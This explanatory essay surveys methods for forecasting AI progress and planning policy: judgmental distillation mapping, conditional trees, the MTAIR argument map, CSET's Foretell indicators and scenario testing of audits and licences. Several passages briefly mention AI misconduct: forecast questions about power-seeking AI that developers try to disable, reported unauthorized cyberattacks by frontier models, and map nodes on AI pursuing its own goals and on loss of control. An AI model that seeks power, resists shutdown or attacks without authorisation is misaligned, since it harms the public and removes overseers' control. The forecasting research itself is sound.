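*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) compared human teams with and without AI assistance in ten workshops with 54 participants. The assistance improved the teams' assessments of a chatbot companion, but did little for the quality of their assessments of a system that allocates kidneys for transplant. Govers and colleagues suggest that current AI may be limited where deep expertise matters. The study tested help for people, so it bears only indirectly on simulated panels. AI governance includes both questions where models may help and questions where they may be limited. A great deal has been written about why companies race, but much less about what would persuade a particular senator to change a vote.

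Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, cites research in which groups of language models sometimes forecast as accurately as the best human forecasters, but she argues that AI should support policymakers' judgement, not replace it. Forecasting results are also hard to transfer to cross-impact balance, because its scores, such as −2 for the influence of racing on a law, cannot be checked against events. The most direct test would be to give human experts and a model the same descriptors and see whether different combinations survive.

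Until someone does this, a group could let a model fill in the matrix and ask experts to check the scores that decide the result. In the small example, those would include how an incident or a slowdown by laboratories would affect a law. The experts would then spend their time on a few disputed questions about Congress instead of hundreds of routine ones. They should also check a random sample of the other scores, because a mistake there could hide which scores decide the result.

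## Judgmental distillation mapping: from expert judgement to dated probabilities

Cross-impact balance can show which developments support one another, but it gives no dates or probabilities. An official deciding how soon to prepare for a new kind of AI needs both. Ross Gruetzemacher proposed judgmental distillation mapping (JDM) to supply them. In *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), he objected to forecasts that give only a date for human-level AI. He wanted a map of the technologies that could lead to transformative AI, with a range of possible dates for each.

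In judgmental distillation mapping (JDM), experts estimate dates for technologies that are fairly close and judge how more distant technologies depend on them. A computer uses those judgements to calculate the later dates, so nobody has to guess directly when human-level AI will arrive.

### How the experts build the map

A forecaster, or preferably a team, starts with three kinds of material:

- Data and statistical forecasts. These include trends extended into the future and the results of tech mining, in which analysts search patents, papers and web pages for signs of where research is growing.
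- Judgemental forecasts. Surveys and interviews are close to essential. The team can add a Delphi study, a prediction market (where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens) or superforecasting, which relies on people with excellent forecasting records.
- Scenarios. These can come from interviews, an earlier round of JDM, or the workshop that Gruetzemacher and Paradice designed for mapping paths to AGI.

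A survey for this purpose can ask about several kinds of AI. At three AI conferences in 2018, Gruetzemacher surveyed experts on five levels of transformative AI. The experts forecast the earliest dates for the narrower levels, with the least uncertainty. This is encouraging for a method that begins with nearby technologies, although less uncertainty among experts does not prove that they are right.

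The team then works through these steps:

1. It breaks the material into pieces small enough for one person to judge and decides which experts should see which pieces.
2. It writes questions for each expert and asks them in interviews or questionnaires.
3. It combines the answers, puts some experts' concerns to the others, and repeats the rounds until it has a single map.
4. It picks out the first-order nodes, meaning the technologies that people can forecast with existing techniques.
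5. It gives each first-order node a probability distribution, which divides 100 per cent among the possible dates.
6. A computer simulates dates for all the later nodes.

In Gruetzemacher's example, the interviewer shows an expert a graph that extends a trend into the future and asks whether the extension is reasonable. An expert who disagrees explains why and describes a more plausible trend. The interviewer can then ask what economic limits might stop the trend, whether anyone could remove them, and whether AI research is comparable to nuclear physics or rocket science. This takes longer than an ordinary survey, but the answers include the reasons the team needs to draw the map's arrows.

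Each node on the finished map is a technology, and each arrow has a weight that represents the strength of the causal link. Gruetzemacher expected most maps to have 6 to 20 nodes, although his table comparing mapping techniques allows up to 30. A map can include several routes to the same result and can end in different forms of transformative AI, such as a single human-level system or a large collection of specialised services.

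He illustrated what a finished map would look like with an example on which technologies such as natural language understanding depended on several inputs. He assigned the inputs' distributions at random, so no expert supplied the map's dates, and he stated that the result was not a forecast.

The separation between first-order and later nodes reflects a limit on forecasting. According to Gruetzemacher, even superforecasters do no better than chance on events more than five years away. That finding comes mainly from political questions, so the limit for technology may differ. The limit also affects first-order nodes. An expert who gives a nearby technology a 30 per cent chance of taking more than five years must still spread that 30 per cent over distant dates, where her judgement is weakest.

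### Both conditions or either one

The three-event map can illustrate the calculation, although its nodes are political events and those in a JDM map are normally technologies. I is another serious incident, A is accepted audit standards, and S is a binding federal law on frontier AI. The invented probability of I by the end of 2028 is now 70 per cent, up from 60 in the earlier examples, and A stays at 40 per cent. The experts now have to decide what must happen for S to occur.

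Suppose I and A are independent. If Congress will not act without both an incident and a standard, the chance that the conditions for S hold is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. If either is enough, the conditions fail only when neither happens, so the chance that they hold is 1 − (0.3 × 0.6) = 0.82.

I and A may not be independent, because an incident could push auditors to agree on a standard. At the extreme, auditors would agree only in futures where an incident also happens. Both events would then happen in 40 per cent of futures, and at least one in 70 per cent.

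| What S requires | I and A independent | I and A as dependent as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 28% | 40% |
| Either | 82% | 70% |

Dependence adds 12 percentage points to the chance that both I and A happen and takes 12 from the chance that at least one does, because these two figures always add up to 110, the sum of the separate chances of I and A. If an incident instead made a standard less likely, the chance of both would fall, to no less than 10 per cent, and the chance of at least one would rise, to no more than 100 per cent.

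The choice between "both" and "either" matters much more here than the forecast for an incident. If the chance of I rose from 70 to 90 per cent, the chance of both would rise only from 28 to 36. It could not exceed 40 per cent whatever the chance of I, because a law that needs a standard cannot be more likely than the standard. A team could therefore gain more from one good discussion of whether Congress would act without a standard than from months spent improving its incident forecast.

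Strict conditions like these also exaggerate the importance of dependence. In the original example's more moderate probability table, the chance of a law ranged from 10 per cent with neither event to 50 per cent with both. Using that table with I at 70 per cent, the overall chance of a law is 31 per cent if I and A are independent and 32 per cent if they are as dependent as possible. Dependence hardly matters here because standards raise the chance of a law only slightly more after an incident than without one.

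### Simulating dates and delays

So far the figures only show whether the conditions for a law hold by the end of 2028. Congress also needs time to act, and JDM is supposed to produce dates, so it uses Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats a calculation thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs and counts the results.

The team begins by spreading each first-order probability over time. These invented distributions agree with the totals above:

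| | 2027 | 2028 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident (I) | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| Standards (A) | 15% | 25% | 60% |

It also needs a distribution for the delay. Suppose that once the conditions hold, the law comes into force in the same year with a probability of 40 per cent and in the next year with a probability of 60 per cent. If S requires both I and A, its date is

date of S = later of (date of I, date of A) + delay

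If either is enough, "later" becomes "earlier".

In one run, the computer might draw 2027 for the incident, 2028 for the standards and a delay of one year. If S requires both, the law arrives in 2029, too late to count. If either is enough, the law arrives in 2028. After thousands of runs, the share in which the law is in force by the end of 2028 comes close to these figures:

| What S requires | I and A independent | I and A as dependent as possible |
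|---|---|---|
| Both | 15% | 25% |
| Either | 65% | 55% |

The delay cuts the figures by 13 to 17 points, so it matters about as much as dependence. If the team extended the distributions beyond 2028, it could also chart the share of runs in which the law arrives in each later year.

For the first column, the computer draws a separate random number between 0 and 100 for each event. For the second, it uses one number for both events. A number below 45 gives an incident in 2027, and a number below 15 also gives a standard in that year. Real cases would usually fall between these two, and the experts would have to judge where.

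With 10,000 runs, random variation typically moves a result of 15 per cent by about 0.4 percentage points. More runs would reduce that error but would not correct a wrong delay or a wrong choice between "both" and "either". A smooth chart based on a million runs may therefore look much more reliable than it is.

On a larger map, the simulated date of one technology becomes an input for the next, and each added delay increases the uncertainty. If two independent delays each have a typical error of three years, the typical error of their sum is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 years. When two later technologies depend on the same earlier one, each run uses one date for the earlier technology, so the simulation includes that dependence automatically.

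For this calculation, experts have to supply rules in addition to the weights on the arrows. The rules set whether a development depends on one technology or two, and how long afterwards it occurs. A weight of 0.6 does not specify either. Experts may find these rules harder to judge than the direction of an influence.

### How governance enters the framework

Gruetzemacher placed JDM at the centre of a larger framework because the map covers technology but leaves out politics, social change and resources. Forecasters use the results to choose new questions and improve the next map, perhaps once a year so that the experts do not tire of taking part. Planners use them to think about what governments and other organisations should do.

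The planners have two main techniques. With intuitive logics, they write three or four broad scenarios around uncertainties that the map does not cover. Gruetzemacher thought these scenarios would suit politicians and official reports because people can read them without training. With scenario network mapping, the planners explore events in much greater detail, and some of the results may be too sensitive to publish. They can also use a role-playing game to train decision makers and refine the scenarios.

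This order is practical because AI experts are scarce and Gruetzemacher's planning stage doesn't require them. Planners can also study several policies without asking the experts to redraw the technical map each time.

But policy can change the technology dates. A law requiring outside audits could delay the release of new systems, and limits on chip exports could slow research in some countries. If planners add politics only after the map is complete, its dates already contain unrecorded assumptions about policy. One expert may have assumed no federal law, while another expected strict audits. The yearly update would correct some of this, but only after a policy changed or the experts came to expect the change. A team could avoid much of the problem by asking experts for dates under a stated policy, such as no federal law before 2029, and then asking again with the law in place.

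Gruetzemacher briefly suggested a separate JDM process for economic and political events, with the technology map held fixed, but did not develop an example. The calculation for S above is a small version of what such a map would involve. Because the technology map is fixed, the second map could show how a new capability might lead to a law, but not how that law might then slow the next capability.

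The gap is common in AI forecasting. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), most methods mainly forecast when AI will demonstrate a capability, and fewer directly address its deployment or its effects on society. The review concentrates on surveys, prediction markets, trend extrapolation and models based on computing power. It treats scenario planning and simulation as complements to these methods, whereas Gruetzemacher wanted to combine forecasts and scenarios in one process.

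### From proposal to demonstration

The 2019 article only described JDM. In his 2020 dissertation, Gruetzemacher tried out parts of the wider framework, using a survey, interviews, a Delphi study and an analysis of research publications. He also obtained views from leading experts in particular branches of AI. He demonstrated two mapping methods, presumably JDM and the AGI workshop. The abstract reports forecasts from two of the techniques he demonstrated without naming the techniques, so JDM may not be one of them. It gives no dates or measure of accuracy.

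In the same year, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, called for studies to verify the framework because it had "yet to be demonstrated in practice". They wrote the same about the only other framework they considered comparable, a form of forecasting tournament that Philip Tetlock proposed to a US intelligence research agency in 2017 without getting funding. Their claim about the framework seems to conflict with the dissertation, but both could be true if Gruetzemacher had tried the techniques as a researcher and no organisation had yet used the whole framework to make decisions.

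The 2020 paper is a research agenda based on a Delphi study. The organisers invited 32 experts, of whom 15 answered the first round and 12 the second. In the second round, the experts rated questions and methods for importance and feasibility, from 1 to 5. These are some of the average ratings for methods:

| Method | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid (statistical and judgemental) | 4.52 | 3.78 |
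| Delphi | 3.69 | 4.29 |
| Scenario analysis | 3.59 | 4.08 |
| Prediction markets | 3.18 | 3.71 |
| Forecasting tournaments | 2.99 | 3.93 |
| Average of all methods | 3.64 | 3.88 |

Hybrid methods received the highest importance rating of any method. JDM belongs to this category, but so do many simpler techniques, such as letting an expert adjust a statistical trend. Only six people rated the importance of hybrid methods, and Gruetzemacher was the agenda's first author, so the result only weakly supports JDM in particular.

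Among the research questions the experts rated, finding the most plausible paths to various forms of transformative AI, which is the purpose of JDM, scored 4.20 for importance but only 2.83 for feasibility. How to validate forecasts of AI progress scored highest for importance, at 4.62, and well above average for feasibility, at 3.84. The experts apparently thought it would be easier to validate forecasts than to map the paths to transformative AI.

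Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed some modest experiments. In one, forecasters would predict the best score on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, from the sizes of the largest AI model and the largest cleaned dataset. This would be a useful test of the principle behind JDM, because it breaks a hard question into two easier ones and has an answer within months. In another, doctoral students in AI would answer the same questions as people on the forecasting site Metaculus, and researchers would compare the results.

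Other researchers do not seem to have published any applications of JDM since. The method may demand too much work, and rapid progress in AI would make a slow method less attractive, so the lack of applications does not prove that JDM is inaccurate. But without them, a government office has no independent account of what a full JDM process requires or how useful its dates turn out to be.

### Experts and the facilitator

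Gruetzemacher admits that JDM needs many experts and a lot of skilled work. Experts may be hard to recruit, and a project run inside one company may reflect only that company's view. He suggests that non-profits could pay experts for their time, and that companies could recruit their own employees or those of partner organisations. Academics might add a workshop to a conference experts already attend and offer a gift card or help with lodging.

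Getting experts to take part is difficult. In the 2020 Delphi study, most items received ten responses or fewer, even though the organisers allowed partial answers and asked only for ratings. JDM requires more of experts, including several rounds of interviews and written explanations. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also warned researchers without experience of expert interviews against recruiting AI experts, because so few are available and a badly run study could discourage them from joining later ones.

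The facilitator has the most to do, since she breaks up the data, writes different questions for each expert and combines the answers into one map. Gruetzemacher recommends using a team, with experienced forecasters as advisers and people early in their careers doing most of the work. He thinks one forecaster could make a limited map, which might be enough to show that the idea is viable.

He also acknowledges that facilitators have considerable discretion. In the example, one expert might say that a law needs both an incident and a standard, while another says that either is enough. A facilitator who accepts the first view would report 28 per cent, and one who accepts the second would report 82 per cent. A facilitator with no grounds for preferring either view could reasonably weight them equally and report a single probability of 55 per cent, but an official would then miss the main disagreement,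 which is whether Congress would wait for a standard. It would be better to publish both versions of the map, even though distillation is meant to produce one.

Gruetzemacher defends the reliance on experts by pointing out that statistical methods need past cases, which don't exist for unprecedented technologies. Some people also argue that only those who work closely on advanced AI are qualified to forecast it. JDM also uses data, since the experts respond to trends and statistical forecasts throughout the process.

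This is a good argument for consulting experts, but it doesn't show that their forecasts are accurate. Gruetzemacher's own literature review cites a study that found experts' predictions about AI contradictory and no better than those of non-experts, as well as evidence that statistical forecasts of technology have been more accurate than other kinds. He also acknowledges that many AI experts are poorly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they give don't match how often the events happen. His case for consulting experts is stronger for the arrows than for the dates, because a researcher who builds language systems probably knows what they still lack, even if she can't say when somebody will supply it.

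### Missing nodes and simpler rivals

Gruetzemacher says less about what happens when the map is incomplete. Suppose that S requires a willing president as well as an incident and a standard, and that there is an independent 50 per cent chance of having one. The chance that all the conditions hold is then 14 per cent instead of 28. But if there were also an independent 30 per cent chance that pressure from state laws alone would lead to S, the original 28 per cent would rise to about 50. A forecast is therefore too high if the map omits a requirement and too low if it omits a route. Experts cannot correct either error by widening the date ranges of the nodes already on the map, because the error comes from what the map omits.

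Reducing the map to 20 nodes or fewer increases this risk. A facilitator has to drop or merge many of the scenarios she collected, and an unusual route to transformative AI is an obvious candidate for removal. She could list what she removes and reserve some probability for "another way", although nobody would have a firm basis for the figure.

Dependence between the first-order nodes is also easy to overlook. Cheaper computing could bring several technologies forward together, and a fall in investment could delay them all. If a later technology needs five inputs, each with an 80 per cent chance of arriving by a certain date, the chance that all five arrive by then is 33 per cent if they are independent, but could be as high as 80 per cent if the same cause governs them all. The team can add a shared cause such as cheap computing as a node of its own, but only if it has identified that cause.

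Small errors in judging the parts of a question can also compound. If a technology has ten independent requirements and each is 90 per cent likely, the chance of meeting all ten is 35 per cent. Experts who put each one at 85 per cent would get 20 per cent. Their error might have been larger or smaller if they had estimated the technology's probability directly. Breaking up a question helps only if people judge the parts well enough to make up for the extra steps.

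The obvious alternative is to ask the same experts for the final date and take the median. This would take minutes, whereas JDM could take months, and no published trial seems to have compared the two. To validate JDM, Gruetzemacher proposed a pilot with events that would resolve within one to three years, followed by a full project if the early results were good. He accepted that if JDM proved no more accurate than existing methods, its supporters would have to show that it improved planning in some other way.

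A team could include the rival method, direct forecasting, with little extra work by asking each expert to forecast the later nodes before seeing the map. If the direct forecast for a law was 30 per cent and the simulation gave 65 per cent, the team would know that at least one of them was wrong. The experts might have overlooked a route to the law in their direct forecasts, or the map might treat an incident as sufficient to produce the law when none of the experts believes it is.

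## Conditional forecasts arranged in trees and networks

Judgmental distillation mapping needs rules, delays and a computer simulation before a map produces any probabilities. Forecasters can get probabilities more directly by making two conditional forecasts for an arrow. For example, they can estimate how likely a federal law (S) is if another serious incident (I) happens, and how likely it is if none does.

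### Turning a map into questions

I, A and S each have the deadline and clear test that forecasters need, but most scenario maps contain nodes such as "public trust in AI collapses", which have neither. Somebody has to decide which poll would count, how far trust must fall and by when, which forecasters call operationalising a question. This usually loses some of the node's meaning, because trust can collapse in ways that no poll measures.

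For the arrow from I to S, the forecaster gives three probabilities. In this invented example, she puts the chance of an incident at 70 per cent and the chance of a law at 40 per cent with an incident and 10 per cent without one. The overall chance of a law is the average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the chance of each case:

P(S) = 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.31

Forecasters can check only one of the two conditional forecasts against what happens. If an incident occurs, they cannot find out whether 10 per cent was a good estimate for the case without one.

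Larger maps need more probabilities, but the arrows limit how many. The map with insurers has four events, which can combine in 16 ways, so a forecaster who ignored the arrows would need 15 probabilities (the sixteenth is whatever remains of 100 per cent). If she uses the arrows, she needs nine: one for I, two for the insurers' refusal (with and without an incident), two for A (with and without the refusal), and four for S. A map of this kind, with probabilities and no loops, is called a Bayesian network. Nine probabilities are enough only if events with no arrow between them don't directly influence each other. If an incident also pushes auditors towards a standard directly, for example, the map needs another arrow and the forecaster needs more probabilities.

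### Which events are worth watching

Suppose the question about the incident closes a year before the question about the law. If an incident happens, the forecast for the law rises from 0.31 to 0.40. If none happens, it falls to 0.10. The rise is more likely but smaller, so the two changes cancel out on average. The average change is always zero for consistent forecasts, because a forecaster who expects to raise her estimate later should raise it now.

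Squaring the shifts prevents them from cancelling and gives a measure of how much the answer would teach her:

0.7 × 0.09² + 0.3 × 0.21² = 0.0189

This is also how much she can expect the answer to improve the Brier score of her forecast for the law. The same figure comes from p(1 − p)(a − b)², where p is the chance of the event she is watching, and a and b are her forecasts for the law with and without it. An event therefore scores well if its outcome is uncertain and the two forecasts are far apart. Here are three invented candidates:

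| Event to watch | Chance | Law if it happens | Law if it doesn't | Expected squared shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | 70% | 40% | 10% | 0.0189 |
| Accepted audit standards | 40% | 40% | 25% | 0.0054 |
| AI disaster that kills thousands | 1% | 90% | 30.4% | 0.0035 |

The disaster would change the forecast far more than the other events would, but it scores lowest because it will probably not happen, and she will learn almost nothing if it does not.

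An official also has to ask whether the answer would change a decision. If she will start hiring auditors only when the chance of a law exceeds 50 per cent, learning about the incident would not affect that decision, because both 40 and 10 per cent are below her threshold. If her threshold were 35 per cent, learning about the incident would determine whether she starts hiring.

### A sign of a law or a cause of one

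As in cross-impact analysis, one event can be evidence of another without causing it. Suppose there is an even chance that the president comes to favour regulation, and that his attitude affects both audit standards and the law:

| | Accepted standard | Federal law |
|---|---|---|
| President favours regulation | 60% | 49% |
| President does not | 20% | 13% |

Suppose also that the standard itself has no effect on Congress. A forecaster who knows all this will still give the law a 40 per cent chance with a standard and 25 per cent without, as in the earlier table, because an accepted standard is evidence that the president favours regulation. But if an official pays for a standard to be written and accepted whatever the president thinks, the chance of a law stays at 31 per cent rather than rising to 40.

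A sign is as useful as a cause when the official only wants to monitor events, but not when she wants to influence them. To judge the effect of her own action, she should ask forecasters how likely a law is if the government funds a standard this year, and how likely it is if the government does not. The forecasters should assume the same political conditions in both cases. Otherwise, they may treat the funding itself as a sign that the government wants a law.

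### Asking experts what would change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find the events most worth watching to judge whether AI will cause human extinction (a fall in the world's population below 5,000) by 2100. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and extinction risks.

Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then named events that would raise it a lot and were at least 10 per cent likely. By default, the interviewer looked for three successive warnings, originally for 2030, 2050 and 2070. The result was a conditional tree, a simple Bayesian network that branches according to whether each event happens. Interviewees learned the basics in about ten minutes, and the institute offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one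 of the most valuable questions. Interviewees still tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events.

A separate team then wrote 75 questions from the interviews. One expert had worried that AI might keep many people from controlling some important part of their lives, and that the response would be inadequate. The team turned this worry into a question whose answer is yes if any one of five tests is met. One test is whether, by 2030, AI systems keep at least 5 per cent of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election. None of the tests covers the inadequate response, so the question leaves out that part of the expert's warning.

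McCaslin and colleagues measured the value of a question with entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when a probability is 0 or 100 per cent and highest at 50:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

They calculated the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average. In the invented example, learning whether an incident happens would remove about 8 per cent of the uncertainty about the law. The squared measure gives a similar share, 9 per cent, but the two measures can differ widely when probabilities are tiny.

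Eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. The researchers used these quick ratings, along with the guesses of colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose questions for a longer survey. There, the superforecasters were told to spend about 20 minutes on each. Eleven experts each rated a few of the same questions. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25 per cent on average, and the experts put it at 17 per cent. Their average ratings for some of the questions were:

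| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of voting, banking, travel or similar | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system that seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and fairly cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
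| Spending on AI is high but signs of safety are poor | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and aligned with human aims | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The superforecasters learned most from concrete harms, while the experts also put great weight on whether researchers can align AI, that is, make it pursue the goals people intend. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a similar division between sceptical and concerned participants. The eight superforecasters had also taken part in that project, so its results are not independent confirmation.

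A government that wants warnings both camps would take seriously could start with the three questions that scored in the top half with both camps: people shut out of public life, power-seeking AI, and high spending with poor safety. These are only a starting point, because only four to six experts rated each question.

### How much better were the questions?

Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, according to the superforecasters' ratings.

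Much of that lead came from one answer. A superforecaster gave only a 0.5 per cent chance that AI would shut many people out of public life, but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1 to 10 per cent if it did. The question would remove 25 per cent of this person's uncertainty by the entropy measure, but only about 5 per cent by the squared measure. Without that answer, the question's average rating would fall from 3.55 to about 0.5 per cent, and the average for all seven interview questions due by 2030 would fall by about a third. McCaslin and colleagues kept the answer because an unusual view in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger one. That is reasonable, but relying so heavily on one answer makes the figure of nine very uncertain.

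The comparison was also uneven because the researchers chose most of the interview questions for their high ratings in the quick round, some of which came from the same eight people, but chose the website questions for popularity. Two other interview questions, picked at random from the bottom half, averaged 0.14 per cent, almost the same as the ten website questions, at 0.12. Much of the advantage may therefore have come from rating many questions and keeping the best. A forecasting site could do that without interviewing experts, although the interviews produced topics that the sites had neglected.

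Such small probabilities also seem unstable. In early 2024, seven of the superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of four events. Their estimate of the probability of extinction would fall to about 0.3 times its current level if none of the four happened, and rise to 10.7 times that level if all four did. Two of the seven had already roughly quadrupled their own estimates since the survey of July 2023, one from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent and the other from 1 to 4.2 per cent, perhaps because of the news or because they had thought about the question again. These changes were larger than the superforecasters on average expected from most of the events they had rated.

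None of the questions in the longer survey has a deadline before 2030, though an event could settle one sooner. The unauthorized cyberattacks by frontier models in 2026 are relevant to the question about power-seeking AI, which lists hacking as an example. But that question also requires that developers try to disable or destroy a system that cost more than $5 million, so an attack alone would not settle it.

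Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened the extinction question to the public. It uses four of the most informative events, with a pair of conditional forecasts for each. The series runs until 2100, but McCaslin and colleagues suggest an earlier test. Once the 2030 questions have closed, researchers could ask the same people to estimate the probability of extinction again and see whether their estimates changed as they had predicted. This would test how well people predict their own reactions, but not whether those reactions were right.

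### A map of disputed premises

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project began with the arguments people make about AI and mapped where they disagree. It built on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), draws on a literature review and discussions with experts. The map covers:

- what analogies and general beliefs about intelligence suggest about AI;
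- which technologies could lead to high-level machine intelligence;
- whether progress would then be sudden or gradual, and whether AI would improve itself;
- whether training could produce systems that pursue goals of their own;
- how much different kinds of safety research would help;
- how people could lose control of AI.

An arrow on this map means that information about one premise changes the estimate for another, whether or not the first causes the second. For example, someone who thinks advanced AI will act as an agent with goals has more reason to expect it to redesign itself, and therefore to expect sudden progress. Two people who disagree about the danger can follow the arrows back to the premise where their views differ.

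Some evidence suggests that such maps represent the kinds of claims people disagree about most. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compared chains of reasoning from opposing sides in debates about AI and looked for the premises at the root of each disagreement. In the debate about extinction and similar risks, causal claims made up 40 per cent of the roots but only 29 per cent of all premises, and forecasts made up 26 per cent of the roots but only 11 per cent of all premises. Factual claims were much less common among the roots than among the premises as a whole. The disagreements were therefore mostly about causes and forecasts, which a map shows as arrows and probabilities.

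The project did not fill in the probabilities. Its software can accept them and calculate the results, but the 2022 report presents only a first version of that software and no set of expert estimates for the whole map. Part of the difficulty, according to *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, is that averaging the experts' best guesses would not be enough. The experts may doubt the structure of the map itself, and the organisers first have to make clear what each question means. An expert who rejects an arrow can't sensibly supply a number for it. Meyer's (2025) master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, proposes using frontier AI systems to extend this kind of work with Bayesian networks. That could save labour, but somebody would still have to judge the probabilities.

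### Tying scenarios to indicators

Policymakers often care about questions that are too broad to settle, such as whether tensions between the United States and China will grow. Philip Tetlock, J. Peter Scoblic and Barbara Mellers pointed out that questions precise enough to settle are usually too narrow to capture the big issues. Tetlock's solution was to ask clusters of short-term questions that can each be settled separately. Together, the answers can make one broad view of the future more plausible than another. The argument for combining scenarios with forecasts is that scenarios supply the issues that matter and forecasts show which way events are moving.

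The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tried a simplified version in a project called Foretell. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, started from a two-by-two matrix for 2025, with US–China tensions on one axis and the fortunes of the American AI industry on the other. They wrote three scenarios:

- **Tense Economic-Security Balance:** tensions rise and the AI industry booms.
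- **Virtually Integrated:** tensions fall and the industry booms, with a remote, global workforce.
- **Domestic & Securitized:** tensions rise and the industry declines and relies more on military money.

They left out the fourth combination after experts advised them that it was unlikely.

The next steps were to list trends that would precede each scenario, choose measurable indicators for each trend, and ask a crowd to forecast them. Foretell had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students. The researchers then calculated a "trend departure" for each indicator:

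trend departure = (crowd's forecast − projection from past data) / width of the projection's 95 per cent confidence interval

For example, the crowd expected trade between the United States and China to reach $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion below the projection. The confidence interval was $156 billion wide, so the departure was 142/156, or 0.9, in the direction of greater tension. The other three indicators of tension were visas for Chinese workers with exceptional skills (1.1), American opinion of China (0.5) and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace (0). The four departures averaged 0.6.

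Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely. They did not calculate a score for each scenario, and warned that doing so would magnify errors in the choice and weighting of indicators. For example, if an analyst uses their figures to average the departures for each scenario's trends, reversing the sign where the scenario implies the opposite trend, Virtually Integrated comes first with 0.9, followed by Tense Economic-Security Balance with 0.3 and Domestic & Securitized with −0.9. This result is due to a single indicator, the number of remote jobs for software engineers, which had a departure of 5.2. In October 2020 the pandemic was an obvious reason for a rise in remote work, and it could also have reduced visas without any change in political tension.

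A departure from trend is therefore a reason to look again, but it does not give the probability of a scenario. To get that probability, the researchers would have had to estimate how likely each indicator's value was under each scenario, and these estimates are again conditional forecasts.

CSET's *Crowd Performance Analysis* examined the first 16 Foretell questions to resolve on indicators with past data and concluded that crowds might be good at spotting departures from a trend. CSET's *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results* acknowledges that some questions stayed open during the period they asked about, so some forecasters may have seen part of the answer. The results support the forecasts of indicators but don't show whether the indicators were good signs of the scenarios.

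In a later trial, CSET brought crowd forecasts into a debate among experts and policymakers on one big question. In January 2022, Foretell became part of a larger forecasting programme that supports US government decisions, according to CSET.

### The objection of false precision

Critics can reasonably object that a probability on a speculative map looks like a measurement when it is only a guess. Calculation adds to the problem, because 0.31 looks more exact than the round numbers behind it. If the chance of an incident could be anywhere from 60 to 80 per cent, and the chance of a law after one from 30 to 50 per cent, then the overall chance of a law could be anywhere from 22 to 42 per cent, even with the chance of a law without an incident fixed at 10 per cent. This range also assumes that the map is right, but according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), experts on catastrophic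 AI risks disagree about the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers.

But scenarios without numbers still rest on guesses. An official who funds audit standards but not disaster preparation has already judged their importance, and nobody can see how. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that scenarios without estimates cannot support decisions that weigh one risk or cost against another. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* accordingly starts with cyberattack scenarios and uses experts' estimates of how much AI helps the attackers to calculate the probability that annual damage will exceed a given sum.

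Readers can also correct a stated probability. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* argues that people find it much easier to correct somebody else's flawed model than to build their own. A reader who sees the figures of 40 and 10 per cent can object that Congress has ignored incidents before, replace the 40 with 20, and get an overall chance of 17 per cent. The reader couldn't do this if the forecast said only that an incident "could well lead to a law".

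This reply is convincing for the federal law, because events will settle the question by the end of 2028. It is weaker for extinction by 2100. Other people can still challenge the reasoning behind a forecast of 0.25 or 17 per cent, but for decades there will be no outcome to show which was closer. McCaslin and colleagues found little evidence that such long-range forecasts are accurate. They also note that nobody knows how accurate people are at conditional forecasts, and their superforecasters often began with answers that contradicted each other.

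## How scenario work is used to choose AI policies

Officials can use scenarios to choose a policy even if nobody knows how likely each scenario is. They can work out how each policy would perform in a given scenario, look for a policy that performs acceptably in every scenario, or choose a policy now and decide in advance what would make them change it.

The examples here use three invented scenarios for the years to 2030. AI progress slows down, continues at a steady pace, or speeds up because AI systems do most AI research. The official has three policies to choose from:

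- **Voluntary audits:** developers let outside auditors examine their systems if they wish, much as under the accord of September 2026.
- **Required audits:** a federal law obliges them to accept auditors.
- **Licences:** developers need the government's permission before they train the largest systems.

### Testing a policy in every scenario

Planners often call testing policies against different scenarios "wind-tunnelling", after the way engineers test aircraft. A group assumes that one scenario is true, discusses what each policy would do in it, and then moves on to the next scenario.

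| | Progress slows | Progress is steady | Progress speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary audits | Cheap, and few systems are dangerous | Developers skip audits when a rival is close | Nobody can stop a dangerous release |
| Required audits | Some cost for little benefit | Auditors catch most serious faults | Auditors can't keep up |
| Licences | Small developers give up | Useful systems arrive late | The government can stop a dangerous project |

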